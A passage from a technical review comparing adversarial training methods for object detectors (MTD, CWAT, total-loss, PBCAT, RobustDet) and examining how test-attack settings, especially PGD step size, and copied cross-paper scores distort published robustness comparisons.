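| DN-DETR | 44.8 / 49.1 | 18.4 / 27.7 | 43.6 / 43.8 | 17.5 / 27.4 |

The recipe clearly benefits more than one detector. The only exception is DN-DETR under the box attack, where it adds just 0.2 points. These runs extend the finding about backbones to new detectors, but because they all use total-loss attacks, they don't show whether MTD and CWAT would also perform about equally on those detectors.

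Li and colleagues conclude that the detection-specific parts may not be critical for robustness once the backbone is robust, since the three detectors are within 2.5 points of each other under the class attack. The table only partly supports this. The same detectors are within 0.9 points of each other with ordinary backbones, so the robust backbone isn't what makes them similar.

Better evidence comes from changing the backbone while keeping the architecture and the detection losses the same. Two teams had adversarially trained the same network, ConvNeXt-T, on ImageNet, and their versions classified 44.4% and 48.8% of attacked photographs correctly. Li and colleagues built all three detectors on each version. Under the class attack, the more robust backbone raised scores by 2.6 points for Faster R-CNN, 2.2 for FCOS and 3.1 for DN-DETR. A small difference in robustness on ImageNet therefore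 carried over to detection.

They also tested whether perturbations made for one detector fool another. Perturbations made for the three ResNet-50 detectors left a Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone with an mAP of 41.0 to 42.6. Perturbations made for an FCOS that also had a ConvNeXt-T backbone left it with 36.3. Xie and colleagues had seen the same pattern in undefended networks, where sharing a backbone design mattered more for transfer than sharing a task.

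Li and colleagues' explanation is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers of a network. If the early layers suppress it, the later ones have little to correct, but if the early layers amplify it, the later ones are difficult to train against it. They tested this on a 100-class image classifier, a ResNet-50, by adversarially training one half of the network while keeping the other fixed. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. Both halves would belong to the backbone in a detector, so the experiment supports the general mechanism more than the specific claim about backbones and detection layers.

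### How different the three training attacks were

The near tie between MTD, CWAT and total-loss training is less surprising once one writes out what each attack maximises. Let $a_i$ be the classification loss of object $i$ and $b_i$ its box loss. In the formulas that Li and colleagues give, the three attacks maximise

$$\sum_i (a_i + b_i), \qquad \sum_i \max(a_i, b_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i\,(a_i + b_i)$$

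for total loss, MTD and CWAT respectively, where $w_i$ depends on how many objects of that class are in the image. Without its ceilings, CWAT differs from the total-loss attack only in the class weights.

Losses of this kind can't be negative, so for every object

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_i + b_i) \;\le\; \max(a_i, b_i) \;\le\; a_i + b_i.$$

An image that maximises the MTD sum must therefore reach at least half of the highest total loss possible within the budget. In practice it should come much closer to that maximum, because when one loss is much larger than the other, it nearly equals their sum. If the code follows the formulas, the retest compares three versions of nearly the same attack.

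All three also use both losses. The retest included no detector trained only on class attacks, only on box attacks or only on objectness attacks. Earlier experiments found the largest differences in those cases, such as the lead of objectness training on KITTI, and the retest neither repeats nor contradicts those results. It contradicts the narrower claim that MTD or CWAT is clearly better than attacking the sum.

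A direct extension would be to train Faster R-CNN from the robust backbone on class attacks alone and on box attacks alone, and compare both with total-loss training, but Li and colleagues don't report such runs. In their table, the choice of attack still matters with the robust backbone. For SSD under the class attack, the gap between the best and worst method grows from 1.4 to 2.6 points when the backbone is robust.

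*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, left out YOLO detectors because their backbones are custom designs and nobody had released adversarially pre-trained versions. So the recipe is also untested on the detectors with a separate objectness loss, for which the choice of loss has the clearest reason to matter. *PBCAT* also claims that successful adversarial training of a detector requires an adversarially pre-trained backbone, which seems too strong. Wang and colleagues' masked objectness training made pretrained YOLO models much more robust to attacks that create false objects, although with a training budget of only 1.

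### Other evidence that the backbone matters

Independent work supports the importance of the backbone, though none of it repeats the comparison of training attacks. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD with MTD, once with batch normalisation layers and once without. Under attacks limited in overall size, the version without them scored 16.8, compared with 7.5 for the other, when the attack raised the classification loss, and 33.3 compared with 24.9 when it raised the box loss. It also scored 17.5 points higher on clean images. Both runs used the same rule for choosing the training attack, so a change in the network can have a larger effect than the differences that earlier papers credited to that rule.

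Lébé and colleagues found another sign of the backbone's influence in detectors that had no adversarial training. Their networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and one setting in the classification loss controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Changing that setting also changed how well the detector resisted box attacks, even though the box loss stayed the same. They suggest that the setting works through the features the backbone learns, and cite Li and colleagues' result as consistent with this.

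Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tried using a diffusion model as the backbone. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, normally to generate new ones. They froze the model, added noise to each input image, and trained detection layers on the model's internal features, using only clean images. On VOC, one version scored 59.2 mAP on clean images, 36.5 under a class attack and 43.6 under a box attack. These scores look better than those of most adversarially trained detectors, but they come from the attack settings of the RobustDet paper, which Li and colleagues had found too weak. One of their adversarially trained versions scores slightly higher under the class attack than on clean images, 57.2 against 57.0, which also suggests that the attack was not working well. The idea is promising because it needs no adversarial training, but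 it still has to be tested against stronger attacks.

Two broader comparisons suggest the same for detectors with mostly ordinary training. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, a few detectors were both accurate and relatively robust to attacks, but only with large backbones. *Robust Onion* (2026), which covers detectors that find objects named in a text prompt, reports that models with similar backbones are similarly robust and that added modules matter far less. That result applies to blur, pixelation and similar faults, not to attacks optimised against the network.

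### Where the design of the attack still matters

The strongest evidence against a broad reading of the retest comes from the group behind it. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested detectors against printed patches and against clothing textures designed to hide the wearer. They compared the recipe with their new method, PBCAT, which uses the same kind of robust backbone and also raises the total loss. PBCAT changes the form of the training perturbation. Besides a faint pattern over the whole image, with a budget of 4, it adds much stronger patches to about half of the objects. Within each patch it perturbs only the squares where the loss is most sensitive. The scores are average precision for people:

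| Detector and training | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, MTD without a robust backbone | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, recipe | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, recipe | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
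| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, recipe | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

On Faster R-CNN, the recipe beats MTD by 29.1 points against one clothing texture but by only 1.5 against the patch. Replacing the recipe's training perturbation with PBCAT's adds 16.8 to 29.7 points. Both versions use the same backbone and loss, so much of the robustness depends on where the training perturbation falls and how strong it is. Wang and colleagues' mask had a similar effect on YOLO detectors.

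The recipe also leaves FCOS weaker against the patch than ordinary training does, and it gives DN-DETR no protection against either kind of clothing. The three detectors scored similarly under the class attack on MS-COCO, but that similarity doesn't extend to attacks unlike those used in training.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, object more directly to the idea that the training attack is unimportant. They found that training on a mix of strong attacks, some aimed at positions and some at classes, made detectors more robust than training on any single attack. They also describe adversarially pre-trained backbones as highly effective, so they don't treat the two approaches as rivals.

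The attacks in their benchmark differ far more than the three in the retest. On YOLOv3, the mislabeling attack EBAD reduced the share of objects found with the right class by 51.0%, but average precision with all classes merged into one by only 19.5%. PhantomSponges, which adds false objects, lowered both measures by roughly a tenth. Training on one of these attacks exposes a detector to little of the damage the other does, whereas MTD, CWAT and total-loss attacks all expose it to both kinds of loss. It is therefore possible that mixing very different attacks helps while the exact formula for combining two losses hardly matters.

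## Whether the published scores can decide between the views

The evidence for each training attack consists of tables of detectors' mAP under attack, and these scores depend on the test attack as well as on the detector. A weak test attack makes a fragile detector look robust. The clearest example is RobustDet, a defence by Dong and colleagues, which scored 41.5 mAP under a class attack in its own paper but 0.7 when Li and colleagues repeated the attack with smaller steps.

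### RobustDet and its retest

Earlier adversarial training had lowered SSD's score on clean images by more than 20 points, and Dong and colleagues suspected that clean and attacked images require conflicting changes to the weights. They briefly trained an MTD-trained detector further on one kind of image and measured its loss on the other. The loss rose for most images in both directions, and training on attacked images harmed performance on clean ones more than the reverse.

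RobustDet therefore uses different filters for the two kinds of image. (A filter is a small grid of weights that a layer slides across the image.) A separate network, the discriminator, first examines the image and outputs $M$ probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. Each adapted layer stores $M$ versions of its filters and uses their weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i.$$

Suppose there are two versions, and one weight is 0.8 in the version for clean images and 0.2 in the version for attacked images. If the discriminator gives a 95% probability that the image is clean, the layer uses a weight of 0.77. If it gives a 95% probability that the image is attacked, the layer uses 0.23.

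This design lets the detector keep its ordinary filters for ordinary images, but an attacker may be able to fool the discriminator too. Dong and colleagues therefore added a training loss that separates the discriminator's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without that loss, the score under the class attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3. A second version of RobustDet, which also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features, reached 45.9.

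Li and colleagues tested the first version with the code and weights that Dong and colleagues had released. They kept the budget of 8 and changed only the step size of the PGD attack, from 8 to 2:

| Detector and test | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended SSD, original test | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| RobustDet, original test | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
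| Undefended SSD, retest | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| RobustDet, retest | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

RobustDet scored slightly worse than an undefended SSD. Li and colleagues found that its discriminator worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates could get past it. This probably explains why the scores are so close. If the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, the detector uses the filters it learned for clean images, which have little protection against attacks.

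### Why the step size matters

Take a single pixel value and a budget of 8. Suppose the loss is highest when the value rises by 3 and falls off evenly on both sides, so that a change of $\delta$ gives a loss of $5 - |\delta - 3|$. PGD then moves the value as follows:

| After step | Step size 8: change | Step size 8: loss | Step size 2: change | Step size 2: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
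| 1 | +8 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | +4 | 4 |
| 3 | +8 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | +4 | 4 |

With steps of 8, the value jumps back and forth over the peak. After 20 steps it is back where it started, so the attack has achieved nothing. With steps of 2, it stays within 1 of the peak. A value that starts unchanged can reach only −8, 0 and +8 with steps of 8, but it can reach nine values with steps of 2. In a real image, up to 270,000 values change at once, so the gradient used to choose the step may no longer be accurate for the changed image.

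Large steps work well if the loss keeps rising to the edge of the budget. That seems to be roughly true of undefended detectors, since the large-step attack reduced an undefended SSD to 1.8 mAP and the small-step attack reduced one to 1.3. Researchers often check that an attack works by running it on an undefended detector, but this can't show whether its steps are too large for a defended one. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps from one to 20, and RobustDet seemed robust throughout, but more steps don't help an attack much if each one still crosses the whole budget.

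*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends asking what attack could defeat the particular defence, and says that tests that ignore the defence's design are of very limited use. It also warns about gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients unhelpful to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. RobustDet's gradients were still useful, since an ordinary gradient attack succeeded once it took smaller steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to the defence could also substantially bypass existing defences against printed patches.

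MTD and CWAT, the class-weighted joint method, have no discriminator that an attack could fool, and the versions that Li and colleagues retrained kept about 20 mAP under the small-step class attack. Adversarial training on either kind of example therefore produces real robustness. But RobustDet's failure shows that a large lead in a published table can come entirely from how the detectors were tested.

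### Scores under dense adversary generation

Dense adversary generation (DAG), the attack that pushes each candidate box towards a wrong class, appears in all the main papers on robust SSDs. The papers disagree widely about how much damage it does to a detector with no defence:

| | MTD paper (2019) | CWAT paper (2021) | RobustDet paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of adversarial training | From scratch | SSD trained on clean images | SSD trained on clean images |
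| Batch normalisation | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Undefended SSD, clean | 72.1 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Undefended SSD, class attack | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Undefended SSD, DAG | 0.3 | 29.1 | 4.9 |

The three papers must have used different versions of DAG. The SSDs themselves are probably not the reason for the disagreement, since the class attack gives nearly the same result in all three papers. The original DAG relies on a proposal network, which SSD lacks, so adapting it means choosing which of SSD's boxes to attack. It also means choosing when to stop and whether to impose a budget, which the original lacks. Zhang and Wang used sign steps within a budget of 8, and Dong and colleagues ran 150 steps. Chen, Kung and Chen say only that they implemented the attack for one-stage detectors.

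Chen, Kung and Chen's version of the attack is much milder than the others. Their MTD model scored 48.6 under it, higher than its 46.6 on clean images. Zhang and Wang's MTD model scored 28.5 under their own version.

The difference becomes misleading when a later paper copies these scores into one table. When Chen, Kung and Chen tested MTD and CWAT with the same version of DAG, CWAT led by only 1.7 points, 50.3 to 48.6. Dong and colleagues' table shows a 21.8-point gap under DAG, with CWAT at 50.3 and MTD at 28.5, but the MTD score comes from Zhang and Wang's version of the attack and the CWAT score from Chen, Kung and Chen's.

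The same table gives each method's gain over an undefended SSD, but it subtracts Dong and colleagues' own baseline of 4.9 from every score. MTD then gains 23.6 points and CWAT 45.4. If one subtracts the baseline from the paper that produced each score, MTD gains 28.2 and CWAT 21.2, so their order reverses. (This is still not a fair comparison, because a gain from 0.3 under a strong attack isn't equivalent to the same gain from 29.1 under a weak one.)

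The MTD row in Dong and colleagues' table appears to combine scores from two different detectors. The scores on clean images and under the class attack, box attack and DAG match Zhang and Wang's original. The score of 18.2 under the class-wise attack matches the version that Chen, Kung and Chen trained themselves, which scored 22.1 under their class attack, not the 29.1 listed in the row. RobustDet also had no batch normalisation, while the copied MTD and CWAT models did. Lébé and colleagues later found that removing batch normalisation from an MTD-trained SSD more than doubled its score under a class attack. The table therefore couldn't have isolated the benefit of RobustDet's filters even if the attacks had been strong enough.

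Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems. Zhang and Wang compared MTD with total-loss training using the same detector and code, so MTD's 10.8-point lead under the class attack is evidence about the training attacks in that setting. The lead may still depend on how they made the training examples.

### One training step or many

Zhang and Wang's training attack takes a single step of size 8 for each loss. Chen, Kung and Chen use ten-step PGD or a faster scheme that reuses gradients over four passes, and Dong and colleagues use 20 steps. One-step training takes less compute, but it can produce a network that resists only one-step attacks.

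Suppose a one-step attack always changes a certain pixel value by +8. Training lowers the loss at that change. One network could do this by lowering the loss at every change from 0 to +8, which would make it robust. Another could learn a loss of 0.2 at 0, 5.0 at +4 and 0.3 at +8. Both would appear successful in one-step training, because it never tests a change of +4. PGD with steps of 2 would find the high loss at +4 and fool the second network.

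Researchers working on image classifiers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues saw it in classifiers they had trained on FGSM images of everyday objects. These networks classified about nine in ten FGSM images correctly but almost none of the PGD images.

MTD's random starting point should reduce the danger, because it leaves many pixel values short of the edge, and the network can't do well by lowering the loss only at the edge. Small changes are still underrepresented, however.

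Zhang and Wang checked for such a failure by attacking their class-trained and box-trained SSDs with increasing numbers of PGD steps. These detectors' scores stayed fairly stable, while the undefended SSD's fell towards zero. But Li and colleagues report that the earlier papers set the PGD step size equal to the budget. If Zhang and Wang did so here, their check has the same weakness as the one RobustDet passed.

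Other results suggest that one-step training doesn't collapse in detectors. Choi and Tian trained YOLOv4 on FGSM images, and on KITTI all their trained models beat the undefended one under ten-step PGD, by 7.7 to 21.0 points. Lébé and colleagues trained an SSD with the MTD algorithm and attacked it with 40-step PGD at five times the training budget. It scored 16.8 mAP under the class attack, compared with 0.8 for an undefended SSD. This is good evidence if they kept MTD's original single step, although they measured the budget differently.

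A smaller loss of robustness could still distort the comparison between training methods if it affects one loss more than another. The scores that Chen, Kung and Chen reprint for the single-loss models hint at this:

| Training attack | Class attack, one step | Class attack, ten steps | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class attack, reprinted | 30.9 | 23.6 | 24% |
| Box attack, reprinted | 26.3 | 14.6 | 44% |
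| MTD, fast version | 31.1 | 22.1 | 29% |
| Total loss without ceilings | 26.6 | 17.3 | 35% |

The box-trained model loses the largest share of its score when the attack takes more steps, so a one-step test would make box training look better than it is. The total-loss model also loses somewhat more than the MTD model. However, no model's score collapses, and the MTD and total-loss models here did not use Zhang and Wang's one-step training, so the table can't show whether that training weakened the total-loss model in the 2019 comparison. Finding out would require training models with both methods, using one step and ten, and testing all four against attacks with small steps.

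The number of steps also doesn't fully measure a training attack's strength. RobustDet was trained on 20-step attacks, but if those steps were as large as in its original tests, its discriminator was trained on few of the intermediate changes that later defeated it. An attack that recycles gradients can match a much slower one, as the four-pass scheme of Li and colleagues did.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

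A fair experiment would train the same detector several times and change only the loss that the training attack raises. This is difficult because other choices also affect the score. In the experiments of Lébé and colleagues and Li and colleagues, batch normalisation, the choice of backbone, its learning rate and the number of passes per batch each changed the score under the class attack by more than 3 points.

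All versions should therefore start from the same weights and use the same backbone, optimiser and attack budget. They should also get the same amount of computation, so if MTD takes one step per loss, the total-loss attack could take a second step or use a second starting point. It would be best to report results at equal step counts too, since extra steps could change the kind of adversarial example as well as its strength.

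The training attacks should include one on the class loss alone, one on the box loss alone and, if the detector has an objectness loss, one on that alone. They should also include a random choice between the class and box attacks. These simple attacks are needed to show whether a more elaborate one, such as MTD or CWAT, improves on them.

Comparing the methods reliably requires several training runs of each. The papers compared here give only one score per model, so they don't show how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation were 1 point, a figure invented for illustration, two equally good methods with one run each would differ by 2 points or more about one time in six. With five runs each, their averages would differ that much only about one time in 600. Many of the published gaps between MTD, CWAT and total-loss training are smaller than 2 points.

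Researchers should test each trained detector against attacks on each loss, attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change label, and at least one attack that none of the training methods used. They should try several step sizes on each detector and score it on the most damaging one. Li and colleagues settled on a step size of a quarter of the budget for all their tests, but the most damaging size could differ between detectors. Researchers should also use separate validation images to choose settings such as loss ceilings, so that the test scores don't favour the method with the most settings to tune.

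### How close recent benchmarks come

Winter and colleagues say that existing attacks and defences are nearly impossible to compare thoroughly because papers use different datasets and measure success and perturbation size differently. Their 2026 benchmark evaluates attacks under common conditions and compares training on one attack with training on a mixture. But the attacks differ in more than the loss they raise, so the results can't isolate the effect of the loss.

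*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests every detector in one software toolbox, with 20 steps for every attack, but it leaves attacks designed for detectors, including DAG, and the benchmarking of adversarial training methods to future work. Li and colleagues' retest does compare training methods under the same conditions, but it includes no models trained on a single loss and no vanishing, fabrication or mislabeling attacks.

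Lébé and colleagues come closest to a full set of test attacks. They ran six on every SSD, with 40 steps for the class and box attacks, 100 for DAG and 50 for the three targeted attacks. They chose these numbers so that the attacks would use the whole budget on every model. Two of their detectors show why the variety matters. Both trained with MTD and without batch normalisation, but one also has layers that limit how much a change in the input can grow:

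| Detector | Clean | Class | Box | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SSD with limited layers | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

The ordinary SSD does better under the class and box attacks, the two that MTD uses in training, but the SSD with limited layers does better under the other four, by 1.6 to 15.3 points. A comparison that used only the class and box attacks, as many of the earlier ones did, would have ranked the ordinary SSD higher.

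These scores can't be compared with those from tests that let each pixel value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, because Lébé and colleagues cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation at 5, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing all 270,000 values of a 300 by 300 image by 8 levels would give a length of 16.3, more than three times their cap, but their attacks can change a few pixels by far more than 8 levels. They also used only one rule for choosing the training attack, so deciding between the views would require repeating their experiment with class, box and total-loss training.

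## Whether robustness to one kind of error carries over to another

Robustness to one kind of error carries over to others to some extent, at least for the SSD detector. Lébé and colleagues trained SSDs with MTD, using only class and box attacks, and then tested them against attacks that make objects vanish, appear or change label. The MTD-trained SSD scored between 32.6 and 38.4 mAP under these three attacks, while an ordinary SSD scored less than 1 mAP under each.

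These scores are about twice the 16.8 that the same detector kept under the class attack, but the targeted attacks seem to be weaker in general, perhaps because they have to produce a particular output while a class attack can cause any error. Lébé and colleagues also tested an SSD that had no adversarial training, only layers that limit how much a change in the input can grow. At a smaller budget of 3, it scored 16.6 under the class attack and between 37.4 and 52.0 under the three targeted attacks. MTD's higher scores under the targeted attacks therefore don't show that it protects better against goals it never trained on.

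The detector's training had also partly covered the three goals, since a class attack on SSD can cause all three errors. A YOLO detector with a separate objectness score would be a harder test, because a class attack on it mostly changes labels.

### How a detector can resist one error and not another

Vanishing and fabrication push a detector's scores in opposite directions, so a detector could learn to resist one in a way that makes the other easier. Take a box on a dog with an objectness of 0.90 and a box on empty grass with 0.01. Suppose an attack can move the raw output behind each score by 4 in either direction. Training could respond by raising all raw outputs by 3, or by making the network less sensitive, so that the attack moves them by only 1:

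| Objectness | Dog, clean | Dog, vanishing attack | Grass, clean | Grass, fabrication attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| All raw outputs raised | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Less sensitive network | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Both responses protect the detection of the dog equally well, but raising the outputs makes a false object on the grass much more likely. Training only on vanishing attacks would not discourage this, because the attack also lowers the objectness of the grass box, which hides the side effect. Including clean images would help, because the grass box would then have an objectness of 0.17 and add to the loss. Including fabrication attacks would help more.

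### Training on one goal and testing on another

Winter and colleagues ran the most direct experiments. They started with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models trained on MS-COCO, fine-tuned copies of each on PASCAL VOC images altered by different attacks, and tested every copy against all the attacks. YOLOv3 trained for 50 epochs and Faster R-CNN for 20.

Two of the attacks, CAA and EBAD, change labels. CAA also exploits the way objects appear together, and can create some false detections as a side effect. OSFD distorts the network's internal features and has no particular error as its goal. PhantomSponges creates false objects while trying to preserve the real ones, and uses one fixed pattern for every image. In this table of mAP scores, YOLOv3 comes first in each cell and Faster R-CNN second. CAA and EBAD are at strengths of 30 and 50:

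| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 / 80.4 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 | 63.9 / 65.1 |
| CAA | 72.2 / 76.9 | 66.3 / 70.3 | 60.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 38.0 | 66.8 / 70.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 / 74.9 | 66.8 / 68.6 | 66.0 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 33.7 | 64.7 / 67.5 |
| OSFD | 73.5 / 74.5 | 65.1 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 51.5 | 69.1 / 67.4 | 65.4 / 68.0 |
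| PhantomSponges | 74.1 / 78.1 | 35.4 / 19.5 | 36.2 / 33.9 | 27.3 / 7.9 | 73.0 / 75.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 62.1 | 68.9 / 65.8 | 67.4 / 68.6 |

Robustness carries over well between the two mislabeling attacks. YOLOv3 trained on EBAD even does slightly better under CAA than YOLOv3 trained on CAA. Robustness carries over unevenly between attacks with different goals. Faster R-CNN keeps 51.5 under EBAD after training on OSFD, but only 33.7 under OSFD after training on EBAD. Winter and colleagues explain this by saying that robustness transfers poorly from weaker attacks to stronger ones. OSFD is stronger in that it does more damage, though its perturbations are much smaller. They change each pixel value by at most 7, compared with 50 for EBAD.

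Making the training attack stronger without changing its goal had mixed effects. When Winter and colleagues raised EBAD's strength from 10 to 50, YOLOv3's score under OSFD rose from 36.9 to 49.4, but Faster R-CNN's fell from 35.4 to 33.7.

Training on PhantomSponges gave the least protection against other attacks. It raised Faster R-CNN's score under OSFD only from 3.6 to 7.9. This is weak evidence about fabrication attacks in general, because the detector may have learned only to ignore one fixed pattern. A fabrication attack computed separately for each image would be a better test. Training on the other attacks raised scores under PhantomSponges by 0.8 to 4.9 points, while training on PhantomSponges itself raised them by 9.1 and 9.9.

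Winter and colleagues also measured localisation and classification separately. They computed average precision with all classes merged into one, which ignores labels, and the share of real objects found with the correct class. These are the results for YOLOv3, with the localisation score first:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 74.5 / 79.9 | 72.8 / 73.9 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
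| OSFD | 77.7 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 62.7 | 73.8 / 78.1 |
| Half of each | 76.7 / 81.5 | 72.5 / 73.7 | 72.6 / 77.3 |

Under OSFD, the detector trained on mislabeling loses 17.0 points of localisation and 13.5 of classification. Under EBAD, the OSFD-trained detector loses 11.1 points of localisation and 19.5 of classification. Each detector therefore loses more on the task that its training attack disturbed less. Training on an even mix of the two attacks nearly closes both gaps.

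### Whether these tests attacked the trained detectors

All these scores probably overstate robustness. Winter and colleagues made the EBAD and OSFD images with full access to the detector they were defending, but they don't say whether they made new test images after fine-tuning it. If they reused the old ones, the test measures resistance to perturbations designed for the detector's earlier weights.

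The results suggest that Winter and colleagues reused perturbations computed with the old weights. Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on only clean images raised its score under EBAD at strength 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to training images that resemble the test images more closely, but outdated perturbations would have the same effect. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 also scored 73.9 under a weaker version of CAA and 73.5 on clean images, which would be surprising if the attack had used the new weights.

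In another experiment by Winter and colleagues, the untargeted version of TOG reduced one implementation of YOLOv3 to 1.88 mAP, but the same images left a different implementation at 59.47. For TOG's vanishing attack, the scores were 17.22 and 66.87. They left TOG out of the benchmark for this reason. They also found no recent vanishing attack with public code, so their comparison doesn't cover vanishing attacks.

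The comparison is still informative about attackers who can't see the current weights, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who can, since they could look for perturbations that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### Keeping the worst attack or averaging over all

A developer who wants protection against several goals can combine attacks in two ways. If $A_1, \dots, A_K$ are the attacks, training can use only the most harmful result for each image, or the average over all of them:

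$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k L(\theta, A_k(x), y)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k L(\theta, A_k(x), y)\Big].$$

Zhang and Wang train on whichever of two attacks raises the loss most, and Choi and Tian choose among three in the same way. Suppose a vanishing attack raises an image's total loss to 3, a mislabeling attack to 4 and a fabrication attack to 9. Under this rule, the detector trains only on the fabrication attack for that image, while averaging would give each attack a third of the weight. If fabrication nearly always produced the highest loss, because a detector has thousands of empty boxes, the detector would hardly ever train on the other two attacks, even if missed objects mattered more to the user.

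When training keeps only the attack that causes the highest loss, the choice of attack can change during training. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, a 2024 survey, describes Det-AdvProp as choosing between attacks dynamically as the model changes. If the detector learns to resist fabrication, the loss from that attack falls and another attack may be selected instead.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh tried both rules on image classifiers, using attacks with different limits on the perturbation, such as a cap on each pixel or on the total change. Neither rule produced a classifier as robust as one trained and tested on a single type of attack. The analogy with detectors is imperfect, because attacks on a detector can have different goals but the same perturbation limit. A detector whose output stayed the same for every image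 within that limit would resist all of them, so the goals don't inherently require a trade-off, though a network with limited capacity may still have to make one.

Winter and colleagues' mixtures are a form of averaging. Each training image appears with only one attack, so a mixture of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD gives the two losses weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on average. Mixing also takes less computation than applying the formula directly, since the developer makes only one attacked version of each image.

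They conclude that mixing attacks with different goals works better than any single attack. This is true if one judges each detector by its worst result in the table above. The mixture's lowest score under attack is 64.8 for YOLOv3 and 62.1 for Faster R-CNN, compared with 53.5 and 51.5 for OSFD, the best single attack. But against a known attack, training on that attack alone is better by 0.2 to 6.4 points, except for YOLOv3 under CAA, where the mixture leads by 3.3. This resembles the trade-off in classifiers, though most of the differences are small.

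In a control in the benchmark's appendix, the other 25% of the images are clean. Replacing them with EBAD images raised Faster R-CNN's score under EBAD from 54.1 to 62.1 and left its score under OSFD at 65.8. YOLOv3's score under EBAD rose from 51.3 to 64.8. The benefit therefore comes from adding EBAD images, not from reducing the share of OSFD images.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from the added goal. If it did, adding CAA to OSFD should also help against EBAD, because CAA changes labels too. With 25% CAA images, Faster R-CNN scored 54.2 under EBAD, almost the same as with clean images in their place. YOLOv3 scored 58.4, about halfway between its scores with clean and EBAD images. Much of the gain may come from training on EBAD's own patterns or its unusually large perturbations.

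Testing a mixture on an attack goal it doesn't include would help settle this. PhantomSponges is the only such test in the benchmark, and on it, training on the mixture beats training on OSFD alone by 2.0 points for YOLOv3 and 0.6 for Faster R-CNN. None of the mixtures includes a fabrication or vanishing attack.

Mixing clean images with attacked ones in training usually reduced robustness. When Winter and colleagues cut the share of CAA images from 100% to 25%, YOLOv3 gained 2.0 points on clean images, but its score under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

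### Repairing backdoors without knowing their goal

Dunnett and colleagues faced a similar problem with backdoors. In their experiments, an attacker has trained the detector either to mislabel or to miss an object whenever a trigger, such as a small blue patch, appears on it. The developer has only a small set of clean images and doesn't know which of the two errors the trigger causes. To repair the detector, they generate attacked images as stand-ins for images with the trigger and fine-tune the detector on them.

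They compared three ways of making these images, each of which changes only the pixels inside one object's box. One raises the classification loss on the predictions matched to that object. Another raises the full detector loss. The third uses an objective matched to the two possible errors. If $\tau$ is the score needed to report a detection, $s_{other}$ the highest score of any wrong class and $s_{max}$ the highest score of any class, it combines

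$$L_{mis} = \log\big(1+e^{\tau - s_{other}}\big), \qquad L_{van} = \log\big(1+e^{s_{max}-\tau}\big).$$

Lowering $L_{mis}$ pushes a wrong class above the cutoff, and lowering $L_{van}$ pushes every class below it. The attack weights the terms by $e^{-L_{mis}}$ and $e^{-L_{van}}$, rescaled to add up to 1, so the error that is easier to cause gets more weight. (A further term concentrates the wrong scores on a single class.)

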